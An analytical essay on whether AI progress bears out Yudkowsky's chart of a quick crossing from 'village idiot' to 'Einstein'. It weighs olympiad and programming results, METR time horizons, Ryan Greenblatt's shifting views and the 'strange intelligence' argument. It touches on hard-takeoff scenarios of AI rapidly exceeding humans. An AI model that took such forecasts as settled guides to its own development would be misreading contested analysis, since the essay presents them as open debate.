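A better argument for the chart came from a commenter who thought it was too early to call it a mistake. The best language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and eight months later two of them had olympiad gold. If models also went from olympiad gold to beyond human comprehension within a couple of years, the chart would look very accurate in hindsight.

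That story starts too low. By September 2024, o1-preview already scored above a typical AIME entrant in single attempts. That July, DeepMind's systems had come within a point of olympiad gold, though with far more time than a student gets. If base models already had much of the ability, the real starting date is even earlier. The prediction about what came next has been more accurate. Within about 16 months of the gold medals, an AI system had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Claude had helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis.

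The blogger Scott Alexander used the Riemann hypothesis to explain what people meant by a hard takeoff. In his example, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the hypothesis and started to build a ring around the sun. GPT-2, an early language model that people sometimes compare to an animal, came out in 2019. The proof came more than seven years later, with a mathematician steering the work, so progress was very slow by the standard of the original takeoff discussions.

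Some defenders use a looser standard. One wrote that the curve would still look close to vertical even if the step from village idiot to Einstein took another ten years, a long slump in AI research and two theoretical breakthroughs. That is true on the scale of evolution, but a claim that fits both one month and ten years doesn't help a government estimate how much time it has.

The chart's proportions can be tested without defining "fast", because the gap between chimp and village idiot is several times the gap between village idiot and Einstein. A LessWrong user suggested counting GPT-2 as roughly a chimp and GPT-4 as somewhat above the village idiot. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years, so by the chart's proportions an AI at Einstein's level should have followed within about a year, by early 2024. Even in olympiad mathematics, AI matched the best contestants only in July 2026,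 40 months after GPT-4, and companies were spending much more by then.

Yudkowsky's later starting point improves the fit. If GPT-4o was the village idiot, the step from chimpanzee to village idiot took about five years, and the step from there to Einstein, in mathematics, took a little over two. The second step is then shorter, as the chart implies, but not tiny. These comparisons are rough, because GPT-2 could write a fluent paragraph, which no chimpanzee can, but could not find food or use a tool. The test also favours the chart because it uses mathematics, one of AI's best subjects, to judge whether AI has reached Einstein's level. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, and AI is still well inside the human range at long office tasks.

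Even if AI crossed the human range slowly by Yudkowsky's old standard, that would not show that Christiano was right in the older argument about takeoff. Christiano had argued that AI capable of making the economy grow by 50% a year would appear years before AI capable of making it grow by 100%, so very powerful AI would arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal. Someone in the 2025 discussion objected that no such growth was visible. If extremely powerful AI arrived within a few years, the world would still be fairly ordinary, which is what Christiano meant by a fast takeoff.

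### Explanations that would save the claim

Several people accept that language models were slow to cross the human range but blame the way companies build them. One commenter proposed that the models rose quickly to roughly human level because they learned to imitate human text, then slowed down because they lacked examples of better thinking. The internet is full of text by ordinary people, but it is very hard to turn that text into a collection that shows only brilliant thinking. The slow stretch would then come from this shortage rather than from a large distance between ordinary and brilliant minds. The commenter believed that Yudkowsky's own explanation was roughly the same.

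If that is right, progress should speed up once training stops relying on imitation. R1-Zero's rapid gains on the AIME under reinforcement learning against a verifier fit that prediction well. But chess programs didn't learn by imitating human text, and they still took about half a century to get from beginner to world champion. Imitation can therefore explain at most one slow crossing. R1-Zero also started from a base model that had learned from human text, so its gains don't show how a system without that training would do.

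Another explanation depends on the difference between intelligence and knowledge. Language models know far more than any person, including much about how to solve standard problems, and this may hide how unintelligent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that performance equals intelligence multiplied by the logarithm of the number of books read. Someone who has read a thousand books could double their performance by doubling their intelligence or by reading a million books. A company that can add knowledge but not intelligence would move through the human range slowly, even if the village idiot and Einstein differ only slightly in intelligence.

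The main evidence for this explanation is that people learn from far fewer examples. A person improves much more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does. A critic in the discussion replied that engineers have hardly tried to make programs learn from few games, because a program can easily generate more games by playing itself. By the critic's rough figures, game-playing networks are also only about a hundredth the size of a language model, which is itself between a tenth and a hundredth the size of a human brain. Larger networks need fewer examples, so the comparison is unfair to the method.

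The same critic doubted that there is any core of intelligence separate from knowledge. In experiments, human infants differ from chimpanzees less in general problem-solving than in how readily they copy other people. Skill in one field rarely carries over to distant ones, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their subject. If human brilliance is largely know-how, a model with a lot of know-how is not missing a separate core of intelligence that people have.

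The knowledge explanation still deserves more weight than the critic gives it, because models seem to need much more practice than people. It also fits the programming models of early 2025, which did best on standard techniques. It fits the 2026 AtCoder finals less well, because OpenAI's system solved new problems that no human finalist solved. To keep defending the explanation, its supporters should say in advance what a model with much knowledge and little intelligence could not do.

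A more radical defence is that the crossing hasn't begun. If language models work in a fundamentally different way from human minds, their progress may be weak evidence of how fast a truly general AI would go from dumb human to smart human. A related argument is that an AI may do most of the tasks in a profession better than its worst members and still be unable to replace any of them, because it can't work reliably on its own for long. One commenter thought this was true of many professions, though probably not therapy or tutoring.

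This defence is consistent, but anyone who says that language models have not yet reached the village idiot can't also use the models' olympiad medals as evidence of a quick crossing. The contest results would not be evidence for or against the chart.

### The reply that progress has been smooth

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed that models had risen rapidly to human level and then slowed sharply. He said that measures such as METR's time horizon had risen steadily and, if anything, somewhat faster after GPT-4. Performance had increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation wherever companies used that computation well, and he saw no clear stall.

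Thane, the commenter he was answering, replied that time horizons were the wrong measure. During one training run, a network goes from random numbers to roughly human ability in months, and engineers only have to keep the computers running. After that, every gain needs new research by people. The old predictions were about a system that would go from random numbers to superintelligence in one run.

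Thane is right that these are different processes, but the comparison gives the training run too much credit. A run ends at roughly human level only because people spent decades working out the architecture and collecting the text. If imitation held models near human level, their scores should have flattened there, and on the available measures they did not. Greenblatt's reply is therefore a strong objection to the imitation explanation, but a much weaker one to the quick-crossing reading, because a smooth curve can pass through a narrow range quickly.

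It is unclear how long the curve will stay smooth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the recent growth, discusses whether the rates of 2024 and 2025 were a one-off gain from scaling up reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) described the opposite possibility, that larger reinforcement learning runs might already have produced a time horizon of eight hours. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about three and a half hours, which is only about four months short of eight hours at the 2025 rate of doubling.

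Greenblatt's view had changed by 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reports that progress had been much faster than he expected on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that the best public models, with good supporting software, could complete half of such tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. That is about twenty times METR's usual horizon, and he had expected four times. He thought the horizon for 90% reliability was much shorter.

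He attributes the gap to the model's ability to check its own work during a task. It writes a set of tests, improves its program until the tests pass, then writes better tests. A mistake does little harm because the model will probably find it later. Easy checking therefore helps both when the company trains the model and when the model does the task. He thinks the second effect is larger. If so, a field where only the trainers can check the work may not speed up nearly as much.

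A model that can always find and fix its mistakes could in principle keep working indefinitely, so Greenblatt expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, all the doublings together fit into 20 months (4 / 0.2), however many there are. Something would stop such a series in practice, but this is how a smooth trend could turn into the abrupt rise Yudkowsky once described.

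His own trials had less dramatic results. He gave models two software projects that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with poor code quality. On a hard AI research task, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas. He thinks this kind of judgement is improving substantially more slowly, and that at the current rate models are at least several years from matching the research taste of top experts.

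A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thought the projects went well partly because they are easy to split up and delegate. A huge team of people who each knew little about the whole could have done them too. If so, long horizons on these tasks are weak evidence about work that one person has to understand as a whole. Both explanations make it harder to read the 2026 results as a crossing by AI in general.

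### Uneven systems on one scale

All of these arguments assume that a machine has a place on the line between the village idiot and Einstein. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There is no natural way to list all the goals and environments or to decide how much each should count. One set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, and another that is about as reasonable might give a very different score.

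Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain what they call a strange intelligence, superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with odd errors even in its best subjects. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives a current example, reporting that the best models have moved a large software tool into another programming language in a week, yet often produce worthless work when asked to do a new piece of research from start to finish. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that excellent results on one kind of test don't prove that a system has general intelligence, and that a silly mistake doesn't rule it out. On this view, neither an olympiad medal nor a failure at arithmetic is enough to place a model on a scale from the village idiot to Einstein.

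One reply in a LessWrong discussion of the chart accepts that AI is uneven but expects it to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If so, a single line would describe the overall trend well enough. A made-up example with two tasks shows the limits of this argument. On each task, the worst person scores 1 and the best scores 10.

| | Proofs | Office work | Equal weights | 90% weight on proofs |
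|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After two years | 14 | 2 | 8 | 12.8 |
| After five years | 16 | 11 | 13.5 | 15.5 |

Everyone agrees that the system starts below the human range and ends above it. After two years, however, it is still inside the range if all skills are weighted equally, but above it if proofs get the most weight. The crossing therefore takes either at most two years or more than two, depending on weights that nobody can justify. The objection is strongest for systems like those of 2026, which are better than the best humans in some fields and far behind them in others.

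Unevenness also explains how language models can look like evidence for both sides. Suppose there are ten tasks, AI takes two years to cross the human range on each, and it starts on one new task every year. It will then pass the best humans on all ten tasks 11 years after it starts on the first. AI can therefore cross the human range quickly on each task and still spend a long time within it overall. Much of the dispute in 2025 was between people who were measuring different things, either the time to cross on a single task or the time to cross on all of them.

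Chilson and Schwitzgebel probably go too far in rejecting the ranking of people on a single line. Someone who is good at one mental task is usually fairly good at similar ones, so a rough ranking of people loses less information than a ranking of machines. In his chart, Yudkowsky put AI on a line that works tolerably for humans. That may be the mistake, rather than where he placed Einstein.

### The readings judged separately

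The crossing somewhat strengthens the headroom reading, which holds that the human range is small compared with what lies above it. OpenAI's clear win at the AtCoder finals means there is room above the best people at that task, though the points don't measure how much. A commenter objected that nothing can be qualitatively above us, since a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation a machine can. But being able to do so in principle has no practical value if the work would take a person longer than the age of the universe. Yudkowsky didn't give up any of this reading in 2025 and had no need to.

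The contest record is almost irrelevant to the brain-design reading, which holds that people's brains differ little from one another. One defender of the chart compared human brains to leading AI models, which have similar architectures and training. In this analogy, Meta's Llama 4 could stand for the village idiot and GPT-5 for Einstein, with only tweaks between them. R1-Zero is a cleaner case because it has exactly the same architecture as its base model and scores far higher on the AIME. The analogy supports the idea that similar designs can perform very differently, so it also supports AI Impacts' objection to inferring a quick crossing from similar brains.

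The quick-crossing reading, that general AI would pass from the village idiot to Einstein in weeks or months, has failed for the AI that people actually built, and Yudkowsky has said so. A defender can still apply it to some future kind of AI, but nothing that has happened so far supports that version. A weaker version has held up well since 2024: once companies can check a skill automatically and produce practice problems in bulk, AI can go from weak contestant to better than the best humans in about two years. That is a useful warning, although the evidence comes from two related fields and a period of extraordinary spending.

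It is still unclear whether the crossing took little effort, but one of the chart's defenders suggested a way to test it. If the human range is small, the chips and electricity that companies used for their best models in 2025 should already be enough to train and run a superintelligence, given better methods that human engineers could find. Engineers can already train a model as good as GPT-4 with far fewer resources than GPT-4 took. If a small laboratory later matched the results of 2026 with the computation of 2024, that would show that most of the extra computation had been needed because of poor methods, not because the human range is wide.
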